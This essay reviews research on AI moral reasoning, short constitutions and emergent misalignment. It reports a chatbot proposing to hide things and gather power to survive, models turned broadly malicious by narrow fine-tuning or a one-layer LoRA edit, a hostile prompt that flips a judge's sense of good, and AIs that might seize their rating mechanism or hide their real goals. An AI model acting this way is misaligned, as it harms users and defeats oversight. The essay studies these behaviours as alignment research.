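Models of all sizes can sound very principled. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including one in which a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. They classified the answers using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. At stages 1 and 2, people think about punishment and self-interest, so they might say that Heinz shouldn't steal because he would go to prison. At stages 3 and 4 they appeal to other people's expectations and the law, and at stages 5 and 6 to abstract principles, such as the value of a life.

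About half of adults reason mainly at stage 4, and only about a fifth at stages 5 and 6. In comparison, 86% of the models' answers were at stages 5 and 6. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 5.17. Larger models scored slightly higher, but all 13 averages were within one stage of each other.

Kasat and colleagues suspect that this is mostly rhetoric, which models learn because the people who rate their answers like to hear about dignity and rights. Their best evidence is that some models justified a choice with stage 5 or 6 principles when the choice fitted stage 3 or 4. This gap, which did not appear in every model, was widest in three mid-sized models, including GPT-OSS-120B, and narrowest in two of the largest, which developers had trained specifically to reason. Across all the models, reasons and choices mostly matched.

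It is unclear how much weight the gap deserves. Kohlberg scored people on their reasons, not their choices, because someone at any stage could decide for or against stealing the drug. Assigning a stage to a choice therefore requires an extra assumption. The scoring was also done by other AI models, which may favor lofty language as much as the models they scored. The finding that small models use this language is much better supported, and it means that we can't judge how well a model reasons about morality by how principled it sounds.

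Older models showed a similar gap between values and judgments. According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues found that the abstract values GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 endorsed barely predicted how they judged concrete situations.

### Right answers for the right reasons

Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities proposed a stricter standard in *Nature* in 2026. Their paper, *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, distinguishes moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving those answers because of morally relevant considerations. A student who copies homework can perform well without being competent, and will struggle when the questions change.

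Joshua May, a philosopher and one of the paper's authors, explained the difficulties of testing models to UAB Reporter (2026). Models have read the standard dilemmas and what philosophers wrote about them, so a good test needs questions they have never seen. It also has to vary both relevant and irrelevant details. Lying to your wife is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning her surprise party, so a competent model would change its answer if told about the party, but not if told that you lied on a Tuesday instead of a Monday. Moral standards also vary between cultures, and no test can settle which of them a model ought to meet.

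May doesn't think current models are morally competent, though future ones might be. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues instead that the best models probably reason about morality better than the median human, and recommends checking this by asking one about a dilemma of your own. But that tests performance rather than competence, and May doesn't dispute that models perform well. Even a model that is competent in the roadmap's sense might not care about anyone.

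Few existing tests meet this standard. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 evaluations and found that they mainly check whether models match human judgments about carefully selected cases. Such cases don't test the difficult task of noticing which facts matter. In *Discerning What Matters*, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, six leading models generally did better than ordinary people on standard moral stories, but several did worse than people when the researchers mixed the relevant facts with many irrelevant ones.

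Later, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) also added irrelevant details to moral cases, with more encouraging results. The details changed how many morally relevant features eight models listed, but had much less effect on which ones they listed. The disagreement may be partly about what counts as failure, since a model that lists six considerations instead of eight could still have noticed everything important.

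The most informative comparison of large and small models comes from a dispute over a test called MoReBench. Professional philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and an AI judge checked models' essays against the lists. *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)* reports that models averaged 77.5% on avoiding harmful advice but only 41.5% on weighing competing considerations.

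Zhu and Lazar argued in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) that this was unfair, because no sensible essay mentions everything that might be relevant. They instead asked models to list what might be relevant to each dilemma, as the philosophers had done, and measured how much of the philosophers' list each model covered.

| Model | Philosophers' points covered by its list | Score for its essays |
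|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 58% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81% | 54% |

On average, the three large commercial models beat the four small ones by about 3 points when writing lists and about 15 points when writing essays. The list scores somewhat overstate the models' ability, because a long list can cover most of the philosophers' points without showing which matter most. The essay scores may understate it. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the test's rule that points should be general, and rewriting those lists raised models' scores by 18 points on average.

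Llama 3.2 3B, which has only 3 billion parameters and is far too weak to be dangerous, identified about four fifths of the considerations that professional philosophers thought relevant. So a model can identify most of the relevant considerations long before it is dangerous, but it must be more capable to turn them into a good judgment.

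## How short the instruction can be once a model understands morality

A model that can list most of the considerations in a dilemma already contains a lot of information about morality. Builders who start from such a model only have to add what is missing, which may take far fewer bits than describing human values from scratch.

### Conditional description length

Vergara-Browne and colleagues give formulas for both amounts. Their measure of a task's complexity, the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a chosen score $\delta$ on the task $T$, is

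$$C(T_\delta) = \min\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

Now suppose the program can also use a trained model with parameters $\theta$. The shortest program that reaches the same score with the model's help has the length

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

This is the conditional description length. It leaves out the size of the model and counts only what someone has to add. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model holds about the task:

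$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

For example, a program that translated English into French without a language model would have to contain two vocabularies and two grammars. A program that can call a language model might need little more than the words "Translate this into French:", which are 27 characters, or 216 bits.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried this with three open models on three tasks: school mathematics, translation from English to French, and following instructions. Some of their programs gave the model a prompt with a few worked examples. Others fine-tuned it on stored training data or stored changes to its parameters. The researchers counted all the bits in each program, including the examples or parameters it contained, but treated standard software libraries as free. These are some of their results for models that had only had pretraining:

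| Model | Task | Size of program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | Mathematics | 545 bytes | 72.2% correct |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | Mathematics | 151 kilobytes | 78.4% correct |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | Translation | 499 bytes | Score rises from 22.6 to 34.4 out of 100 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | Mathematics | 625 kilobytes | 67.6% correct, its best |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | Instructions | 3.1 megabytes | 68.5% correct, its best |
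| SmolLM3, 3 billion | Mathematics | 6.2 gigabytes | 58.4% correct, its best |

Without any such program, the models solved between 3% and 30% of the mathematics problems. A few hundred bytes, about as much text as a short paragraph, greatly improved the largest model's score. The smallest model needed 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score. Its three billion parameters take up roughly that much space at two bytes each, so a program of that size could replace the whole model.

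Fine-tuning shortened the programs further. After post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly improved a model's score. This drop may be partly because the developers had included training questions for the mathematics and instruction tests in their post-training data.

All these sizes are upper limits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues defined the information a model holds about a task but couldn't measure it, because they had no way to estimate how long a program would have to be to do the task without a model. They also counted only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it, which might mean trying thousands of prompts.

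None of the three tasks was a moral one, so it is an inference that morality behaves in the same way. The definitions require a score. A mathematics test can be scored with an answer key, but moral questions have one only if somebody decides whose answers count. If the standard is what most people would say about everyday cases, a short instruction is probably enough, since even small models have learned most of the relevant considerations. If the standard is what people would want after long reflection, nobody has an answer key for testing an instruction of any length.

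### A one-sentence constitution

The closest thing to a moral version of this experiment came earlier, in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether a model could learn to behave well from a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". Anthropic had developed constitutional AI, a method in which a language model, instead of a person, judges which answers are less harmful, using a written set of principles called a constitution.

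The experiment had five steps:

1. A language model wrote 97,706 questions that might bring out worrying attitudes in a chatbot, such as a wish for power or a refusal to let anyone shut it down. It worked from 44 example questions.
2. A model with 6.4 billion parameters, partly trained to be helpful, wrote two answers to each question.
3. A 175-billion-parameter model compared the two answers. It had only had pretraining. For each pair it received one principle, picked at random from nine, and gave the probability that each answer was the better one.
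4. The researchers trained preference models, which give any answer a numerical score, to reproduce these verdicts. The preference models had 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters.
5. They trained 175-billion-parameter chatbots by reinforcement learning, using the scores from the largest type of preference model as the reward.

The nine principles were different wordings of the same idea. One was about which answer "someone who deeply loves humanity" would prefer, and another was about which answer was less risky for humanity in the long run. None included a rule that a chatbot shouldn't want power or try to copy itself.

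Kundu and colleagues tested the preference models on nine sets of about a thousand questions, each with a harmless answer and a risky one. One question asked whether the chatbot would say that it ought to shape politics and the economy to serve its own goals. A preference model got this question right if it scored "no" higher than "yes".

The largest preference model did reasonably well, and on some traits it nearly matched a comparison model trained with principles that named specific traits. Its worst result was on chatbots that insist on having an identity of their own, where it was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The smaller preference models did much worse, and Kundu and colleagues concluded that the short constitution was effective only at 175 billion parameters.

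The model that interpreted the principles had 175 billion parameters in every run. Only the model that learned from its verdicts varied in size, so the experiment didn't test how small the interpreter could be. Smaller models failed to learn certain judgements even when a large model had already made them.

Preference models trained with the more specific principles showed a similar jump between 52 and 175 billion parameters, so the vagueness of the principles probably wasn't the cause. The 52-billion version did fairly well on the simplest traits, and the difficult part seems to be recognising subtle attitudes, such as a wish to keep one's options open. Smaller preference models trained on "best for humanity" were quite good at spotting ordinary harm, such as toxic or illegal advice, and the largest one was better at this than a model trained on people's own ratings of harm. Like Anthropic's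 22-billion figure for avoiding stereotypes, this threshold comes from one 2023 training recipe, and later models may not need to be nearly as large.

One chatbot was trained on the short constitution and 97,706 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful answer. Crowdworkers found it nearly as helpful and harmless as a chatbot trained with a longer constitution about harm, and it expressed much less interest in power or survival. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, the chatbot with the longer constitution suggested hiding the thing and building up its own power. The one with the short constitution answered that it wouldn't deceive or harm anyone just to survive.

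Another chatbot, trained without the comparisons about helpfulness, became evasive after about 250 steps and kept telling people to consult human experts. So the sentence had a large effect, but it wasn't enough to produce a good assistant on its own. The full instruction was the sentence plus nearly 100,000 human choices, which take up far more than a few hundred bits.

### One line and a hostile prompt

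A later test, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), used almost the same sentence as a constitution. A language model wrote questions, with good and bad answers, about decisions that robots and AIs face in 824 works, mostly science fiction. In one, a defence computer modelled on Skynet from *The Terminator* has to decide whether to launch a nuclear attack. Three people labelled 264 of the answers, and the main results use the 189 on which all three agreed.

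Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then read a constitution and judged whether each answer violated it. In a second round, the model received a hostile prompt to swap its ideas of good and bad.

| Constitution | Characters | Agreement with people | With the hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| "Do what is best for humanity" | 30 | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 370 | 91.0% | 70.9% |
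| Nine principles from Anthropic | 559 | 91.0% | 76.7% |
| 128 rules written by Gemini | 17,232 | 90.5% | 82.5% |
| The 128 rules after ten rounds of amendment | 309,457 | 91.5% | 92.3% |

Among the constitutions in the table, length made almost no difference. With the normal prompt, the model judged 172 of the 189 answers correctly using the one-line constitution and 173 using the longest, which is ten thousand times as long. The first row, where the model had no constitution, isn't a fair comparison, because it had to say whether an answer was desirable, which is a vaguer question than whether the answer breaks a rule.

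With the hostile prompt it made a large difference, and the one-line constitution did worse than guessing. Sermanet and colleagues think this is because the word "best" means whatever the model takes it to mean. If a prompt reverses the model's idea of good, it also reverses the instruction. A rule like "Do not exit the fenced area" is safer in this respect, since a model can check whether it is following the rule without knowing what is good.

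Making an instruction longer doesn't always help. After one round of amendment, the Three Laws were nearly twice as long and scored higher with the normal prompt, at 95.8%, but their score with the hostile prompt fell from 70.9% to 45.0%. Still, the general pattern is what we would expect from conditional description length. A short instruction relies on information in the model, so when something makes that information unusable, the instruction has to contain more of it.

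The test was easy because most people agree about nuclear war, Gemini had already learned many of the stories, and it only had to judge answers, not act on them. The results are still good evidence against stories in which a clever machine misunderstands a simple order. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that the results also challenge the orthogonality thesis, because a broadly capable model seems to pick up common sense as it learns. But that thesis is about goals, and a machine whose only goal was to make paperclips could also recognise which answers people would approve of.

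### Why developers write more than a sentence

Developers still write longer documents, though these may seem unnecessary if one sentence does so well. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) notes that alignment researchers have drawn on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and cites the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023.

Detailed instructions protect against hostile prompts, and they also give developers more control. If someone who claims to be a pharmacist asks a chatbot for the lethal dose of a common painkiller, "Do what is best for humanity" doesn't settle whether the chatbot should answer. Thoughtful people could disagree, and the chatbot might answer one time and refuse the next. A developer who wants a particular policy has to write it down. Kundu and colleagues found that detailed constitutions gave them finer control over specific harms.

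A constitution can leave out anything the model would do correctly without being told. It needs to cover the cases where the model's own judgement is unreliable, or where developers want something different from what the model would choose. As models improve, their judgement should be unreliable in fewer cases, but developers may have just as many preferences to specify, because those don't depend on how capable the model is.

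Kundu and colleagues also describe a drawback they call potentially huge. A one-sentence constitution leaves the AI to decide what is good for humanity. Its interpretation will reflect a particular culture, and probably a particular language and period, and will depend in some complicated way on the pretraining text. Nobody chose that interpretation or can read it. The researchers didn't know whether their chatbots would treat all groups fairly. They also warn that a model trained on a general principle may seem harmless and then fail in ways nobody predicted.

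Their last worry, which applies to constitutions of any length, is that training might not have made the chatbots safer, even though it removed most of their statements about wanting power. A more capable AI could learn to state goals that differ from its real ones.

Longer documents also have drawbacks. The best constitution in Sermanet and colleagues' test is about as long as a short novel. A model that has to read it before every decision will be slow. Writing the rules down is useful partly because other people can read them and object, but few people will properly check a document that long.

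Even a very long document can't cover every situation. Caputo compares AI models to judges, who have to apply existing rules to cases that lawmakers never imagined. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that lawmakers can't regulate the future completely because they don't know what facts will arise and haven't decided what they would want if those facts did arise. More text can't fix the second problem, because the decisions don't exist yet. When the rules don't settle a case, judges turn to principles such as justice, and a model has to rely on something similar. Kundu and colleagues accordingly recommend specific principles for the harms developers can foresee and general ones for the rest.

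### What GPT-4 changed

These results bear on whether the alignment problem has become easier. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 had made value identification much easier than people at MIRI once expected. Value identification means obtaining a usable function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones.

Barnett distinguishes value identification from understanding. An AI might understand human values perfectly but lie about them or refuse to answer, and then nobody could use its understanding. GPT-4 gives its verdict to anyone who asks, in words people can check, and Barnett thought its verdicts were nearly as good as an average person's. He also distinguishes value identification from making an AI pursue the outcomes that the function rates highly. He didn't claim that GPT-4 had solved that problem.

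Barnett concluded that one part of a two-part problem had turned out to be easier than expected, so people at MIRI should become somewhat more optimistic. One commenter restated this in terms of length, saying that human values may take many bits to describe, but a program can now include an instruction to ask GPT what is good, and that instruction takes very few bits. Barnett accepted this as a reasonably accurate summary. It is the same idea as conditional description length, applied to human values.

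Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good would also be very short. Yet nobody thinks the telephone solved part of the alignment problem. He argued that GPT-4 would be good news only if someone could explain how to use it to solve part of it.

Bensinger's comparison is unfair in one respect. A stranger on the telephone would be much slower than a powerful AI and would understand little of what it was planning, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and follow its reasoning as it happened. But the comparison shows that a short way to ask for advice is of little use if the machine doesn't act on the advice.

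### What people at MIRI had claimed

Much of the argument was about what earlier writing had claimed. In his May 2024 note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky objected to people who read the essay as a prediction that superintelligent machines would misunderstand human values. He pointed out that the Outcome Pump in the story isn't an AI, and said he would have used an AI as the example if he had been writing about what AIs couldn't do.

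In a comment under the essay, Yudkowsky estimated that a machine with enormous power might need a few tens of thousands of bits of information about human values, which would fit on a few pages of plain text. He said the exact number hardly matters, and that anything between a hundred bits and a billion is approximately the same problem. It matters more that the information becomes part of what the machine wants, and not only what it knows. The essay didn't say how hard this would be, and it left open the possibility that people could do it by typing in 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

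Barnett answered that he had never accused anyone at MIRI of thinking that a superintelligence wouldn't understand people. He claimed instead that they had treated it as hard both to state a good enough function and to get an AI to pursue it. As evidence he cited a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic, and his first explanation was that Mickey's instruction had left out other things Mickey cared about.

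Both readings have some support. The talk and the story of the burning building both present an incomplete instruction as a serious difficulty, and in the story each new condition still allows another disaster. But neither implies that an AI couldn't predict what people would say about the result. Yudkowsky had in mind a machine that knows what people want but has the wrong goal.

Timing explains part of the misunderstanding. Bensinger had argued years earlier that builders must write an AI's goal before it understands what they mean. People at MIRI have since conceded that language models became good at language earlier than they expected. This error matters because builders can now refer to a model's understanding when they choose a goal, though the machine may still not adopt the goal they choose.

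### Ordinary judgement and idealised values

Steven Byrnes suggested that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant the answers people give when asked what they value or what they would do. People at MIRI meant something closer to Yudkowsky's idea of volition, the values people would arrive at if they knew more and thought for much longer. GPT-4 can supply the first kind, as can almost anyone. Byrnes thought the second kind would require new moral ideas and arguments, which are about as hard to come up with as original scientific ideas and far beyond what GPT-4 could produce.

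If Archimedes had trained a model to judge as well as an average Greek of his time, he would have had an excellent function in Barnett's sense. It would have rated slavery as acceptable, but it would also have rated flooding a room or blowing up a burning building as unacceptable.

Barnett granted that a friendly AI in Yudkowsky's full sense might need idealised values. But Yudkowsky had advised builders to start with a less ambitious AI that carries out limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. People in MIRI's circle had described even this as very difficult in about 2015, and ordinary judgement provides much of what it requires. This is a good reply for limited tasks, but it doesn't apply to an AI that decides the future of humanity.

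Soares objected for a different reason. In his view, the hard part is to single out a goal that would still be good if a very powerful AI pursued it as strongly as it could. It is easy to know that you should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and her driver has a flat tyre, but even a thousand correct answers to dilemmas wouldn't give you such a goal. The AI in the railway example could likewise agree with people about almost every setting of the switches and still choose the crash.

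Barnett asked whether ordinary people could do what Soares was asking for. Soares said they couldn't do it directly, but sufficiently careful people might do it indirectly, by having an AI work out what humanity would want on reflection. Barnett replied that he would allow a language model the same indirect route. Soares thought this would be much riskier, because small flaws in a model's picture of how people reflect could grow into large differences in where the reflection ends. For example, if each step of reflection kept 99% of what matters, a hundred steps would keep about 37%.

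That is a reasonable worry, but human reflection can also go wrong, as it did for Yudkowsky's imaginary Fred, who might have become any of several quite different people. Nobody has an independent standard for judging whose reflection went wrong. The tests of language models can't settle this part of the disagreement either, because they compare models with what people think now. They support Barnett about ordinary judgement but leave open the question of idealised judgement.

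### Having a function and pursuing it

The other substantive disagreement is about how useful a good function would be. Barnett thought builders could connect the function directly to an AI. They would then only have to make the AI care about the function's output, which he thought would be easier than making it care about something as complicated as human values.

Yudkowsky answered that a function has to exist physically, for example as a person who presses a button or a computer that runs a language model. An AI that wanted high ratings could get them by doing good things, but it might get even higher ones by drugging the person or taking over the computer. Barnett was more optimistic. He expected the people in charge to stay in control, partly because checking an answer is usually easier than producing it, and partly because they could use other software to help them check.

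Even if a good goal is short for a model that understands morality, some bad goals are just as short, so brevity can't decide which one the model learns. For example, "Do what the raters will like" is exactly as long as "Do what is best for humanity". A model that understands both sentences could store either goal in about the same number of bits, and the two goals would lead to the same answers in most of its training.

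Barnett had stronger evidence than GPT-4's moral opinions. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he pointed out that language models generally follow instructions the way people intend, rather than only understanding them. He asked how capable an AI would have to be before the predicted trouble appeared. As a test, he described a model that is about as good as the top 1% of people at long computer tasks and can pursue a goal for months, yet still follows instructions as intended and lets people change it or turn it off. Such a model would be strong evidence against anyone who expected trouble at that level, but weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, whose argument is about machines far more capable than any human.

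## What it takes to give a machine good intentions

A function that rates outcomes well is useful only if a machine acts on its ratings. If greater intelligence brought good intentions with it, builders would only need to make the machine more intelligent. If it doesn't, they have to give the machine good intentions themselves and find a way to check that they have succeeded.

### Does intelligence bring good intentions?

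According to the orthogonality thesis, an intelligent machine doesn't have to have good intentions. Nick Bostrom's version allows almost any pairing of intelligence and final goal. Stuart Armstrong's version also requires that the goal not be too complex for the agent to hold and not refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, a highly intelligent machine whose goal was to be stupid would soon make itself less intelligent.

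The thesis is only that intelligence does not guarantee kindness. Armstrong made the point by asking how good a chess computer would have to get at chess before it started feeding the hungry. More intelligent AIs could still usually be kinder, perhaps because developers put more work into training them, as Myers and Everett (2026) explain in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*.

The usual argument for the thesis goes back to David Hume, who pointed out that no one can work out what they ought to do from facts alone. Learning that a drug would cure a patient gives a machine a reason to hand over the drug only if the machine already wants the patient to recover, or wants something else that the recovery would bring.

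Some philosophers disagree. Socrates argued that nobody does wrong knowingly, so anyone who fully understood what was good would do it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2023) makes a modern version of this argument in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*. This version relies on moral realism, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks of them.

The main example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains as most people do, except for those he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt, and when Tuesday comes he will mind as much as anyone. Bentham's Bulldog thinks a fully rational person would drop this indifference, because the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and that an AI far more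 intelligent than any human would similarly realise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips aren't. The AI would need to discover a great deal of mathematics to take over the world, and Bentham's Bulldog sees no reason why it would discover mathematical truths but miss moral ones.

Intelligence alone would give a machine good intentions only if moral truths exist, intelligence leads to them, and knowing them changes what the machine wants. Bentham's Bulldog thinks moral realism is about 85% likely and gives the orthogonality thesis roughly even odds.

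The philosopher Richard Chappell, replying in the comments, accepted that there are moral truths but denied that intelligence leads to them. He compared the possible sets of beliefs to a giant spider's web with many centres, each of which is a set of beliefs that fit together perfectly. Reasoning moves a thinker along the strands towards a nearby centre. But nothing marks the true moral beliefs, so someone who starts in the wrong part of the web may end up with a consistent set of false ones. False mathematical beliefs, by contrast, may eventually contradict each other.

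Another commenter argued that Parfit's example shows the opposite of what Bentham's Bulldog wants it to show. The man's problem is that he wants something ridiculous. He has made no mistake of fact or logic, so a higher IQ wouldn't help. If we say that a really intelligent agent would never want such a thing, we assume that the orthogonality thesis is false, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

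These replies show that a moral realist can accept the orthogonality thesis, though they don't refute moral realism. Bentham's Bulldog explains the existence of clever psychopaths partly by saying that people often fail to do what they have most reason to do, and expects a fully rational AI not to have this weakness. But even if a perfectly rational mind would be good, that may not help the people building AI, because an AI could become dangerous long before it was fully rational.

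An AI that acted on the true morality might not be friendly in Yudkowsky's sense either, because a friendly AI acts for the good of humanity. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that if killing us all were objectively good, it should happen.

### What people expect of a more intelligent machine

Most people seem to expect intelligence and goodness to go together. Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies with nearly 4,000 people in Britain. In one, each participant read about a character with very low intelligence, either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, and rated the character on seven-point scales. Participants then read that a breakthrough had rapidly raised the character's intelligence to a superhuman level, and rated the character again.

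The researchers told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve whatever goal Tom or OmegaAI was working towards. They also asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding people's norms, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. The ratings rose by roughly these amounts:

| Rating | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 2.4 | 2.5 |
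| Moral motivation | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The rise in Tom's trustworthiness was small enough to be due to chance. So people expected greater intelligence to make both Tom and the AI better at understanding morality, but it made them trust only the AI more. They also expected the AI's motives to improve about twice as much as Tom's.

People had good reason to expect more competence, since larger language models judge more like people in driving dilemmas, but they had no reason from the story to expect better motives. They may have assumed that a machine with very low intelligence can't care about anything, so its motivation could only improve. That would also explain why the effect was larger for OmegaAI than for Tom, since even an unintelligent man can be kind. But when people in another study rated the change directly, they still said greater intelligence would improve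 Tom's and OmegaAI's motives. They expected both to become more trustworthy and more dangerous.

Myers and Everett call this a "moral illusion" of intelligence. They think today's more capable models match people's moral judgements better largely because their developers have put a lot of effort into safety training. Someone who credits intelligence for this match would also trust a highly capable model whose developer had skipped that training.

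### How little it takes to change a model's character

If intelligence doesn't supply good intentions, training has to. Some of the best evidence about how much training that takes comes from models that became harmful. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with deliberate security flaws (recounted in Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The model learned to write insecure code and also began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

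Other researchers have produced the same effect with risky financial advice and bad advice about car maintenance. After such training, a model may give a harmful answer to someone who only says they are bored. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that experts failed to predict the effect in a preregistered survey.

It doesn't take a large model. The first experiments on open models used one with 32 billion parameters, but *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models with only 0.5 billion. (A model organism is a simple case that researchers study in place of a complicated one, as biologists study fruit flies.) That is a sixth the size of the smallest model that could list most of the considerations philosophers thought relevant to a dilemma. In the improved versions, 99% of answers were coherent,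 compared with 67% in earlier work, so these small models weren't just producing nonsense.

It doesn't take a large change to the model either. A layer of a neural network multiplies a list of input numbers $x$ by a large grid of parameters $W$. A method called LoRA leaves $W$ as it is and trains a small addition to it. The smallest possible addition consists of two lists of numbers, $a$ and $b$, and changes the layer's output from $Wx$ to

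$$Wx + (a \cdot x)\,b$$

Here $a \cdot x$ is a number that measures how closely the input matches the pattern $a$. The layer multiplies the pattern $b$ by this number and adds the result to its output. If the layer has 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, $W$ contains 25 million parameters, while $a$ and $b$ together contain 10,000. At two bytes per parameter, $a$ and $b$ take up 20 kilobytes, about as much as 3,500 words of plain text. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* found that one such addition to one layer is enough to make a model broadly misaligned.

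A very short program can turn a well-behaved model into a badly behaved one, so the conditional description length of the bad model given the good one can be very small. This is because the model already learned about many swindlers, bullies and villains during pretraining, and the program only has to make it act more like them.

Studies of what happens inside these models support this explanation. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and a direction is a pattern of changes to those numbers. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different kinds of bad examples converged on the same direction for general misalignment. Adding this direction to a model's internal state makes it behave badly, and removing it from a misaligned model makes it behave much better. Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's internal state into recognisable parts, and found several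 that correspond to bad characters. The most influential part corresponded to a toxic persona, and its activity predicted whether a model would be misaligned.

The researchers who found the shared direction caution that it isn't the only one, so there is no single switch between good and evil. The smallest additions to a model push it in a direction that barely resembles the shared one but has some of the same effects later in the network. Some of the change also applies only to the topic of the training examples.

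### Why the change spreads

Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of examples of risky financial advice. The model could learn to give harmful advice only about money, or to give it about everything. Either lesson would produce the answers in the training examples. We might expect the model to learn the narrow one, because it changes less of what the model does.

Soligo and colleagues showed that a model can learn the narrow lesson, but they had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers outside the topic. The general solution fitted the training examples better for its size than the narrow one and was harder to disrupt with small random changes to the model. It also had more influence on the model's predictions about ordinary pretraining text.

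A likely reason is that the narrow lesson requires the model to check whether the question is about money, in addition to being harmful. Books and websites contain many people who are dishonest in general but few who are dishonest about investments and kind about everything else, so pretraining has probably given the model a ready-made representation of only the first type of person.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for an easy way around this. They trained a model on risky financial advice using various schedules, which control how large a step the training takes at each point. No schedule made the model behave noticeably better elsewhere while it learned the financial advice equally well. They tried this on only one kind of bad advice, so another method might still work. They also found that the model's state before training partly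 predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

If training a model on a few kinds of bad behaviour makes it bad in general, training it on a few kinds of good behaviour might make it good in general, and builders wouldn't need an example for every situation.

### Is it as easy to make a model good?

There is some evidence for this. Wang and colleagues restored an emergently misaligned model's good behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples. Three hundred examples of 300 tokens each would total 90,000 tokens, whereas DeepSeek's pretraining used 33 trillion.

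But this model had been well behaved before, and relearning can be much faster than learning the first time, as when a pianist relearns an old piece in an afternoon. To show that good intentions take as little training as bad ones, researchers would have to start with a model that had never had any safety training and make it good in general with a few hundred narrow examples. Anthropic's experiment with a one-sentence constitution came closer to this, but it used far more examples.

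Training on good examples doesn't always make a model behave well. Zhang and colleagues collected chemistry questions from a website where readers vote on the answers, then fine-tuned models on either the most popular answers or the least popular ones. The unpopular answers did more damage, but even the popular ones made the models somewhat misaligned. A likely explanation is that any narrow fine-tuning, even on good examples, can overwrite part of a model's earlier safety training.

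So a disposition is easy to shift in a model that already represents good and bad character, at least towards bad behaviour and back. This means that builders who managed to give a model good intentions could easily lose them. They would have to make sure that nobody later undid the work, by accident or on purpose, and anyone who can fine-tune the model might be able to.

These experiments also measure intentions only indirectly. Typically, another AI scores how harmful the model's answers to a set of questions are. A model that gives kind answers may have good intentions, or it may have learned only to sound kind. The results are better evidence of how a model tends to behave in conversation than of what it would try to achieve if it worked alone for months.

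These results do show that the change takes very little intelligence on the machine's part and very little computing. But the builders didn't understand what their training would do. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write bad code and it became bad in general, which the experts hadn't expected either.

### Do safe motives have to be human?

Yudkowsky and Soares fear something less familiar than the toxic persona. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training will leave an AI with a tangle of inhuman drives that happen to produce good behaviour during training. They expect at least one of those drives to be open-ended, so the AI could always satisfy it a little more by using more matter and energy. They conclude that a powerful AI like this would take over the world and use it in ways we would not survive.

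In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025), who was about to start a job at Anthropic, agrees that the motives of current AIs may be quite alien but doubts that this makes disaster nearly certain. One of his arguments responds to Soares, who had compared training an AI with human evolution, which never made us care about spreading our genes. Carlsmith points out that evolution couldn't have aimed people at that goal, because until recently nobody had the concept. A language model learns concepts like honesty and harm early, during pretraining, so he argues that they are more likely to become part of its motives. He admits that they might not. Rob Bensinger had argued years earlier that a machine can know what people want without caring about it.

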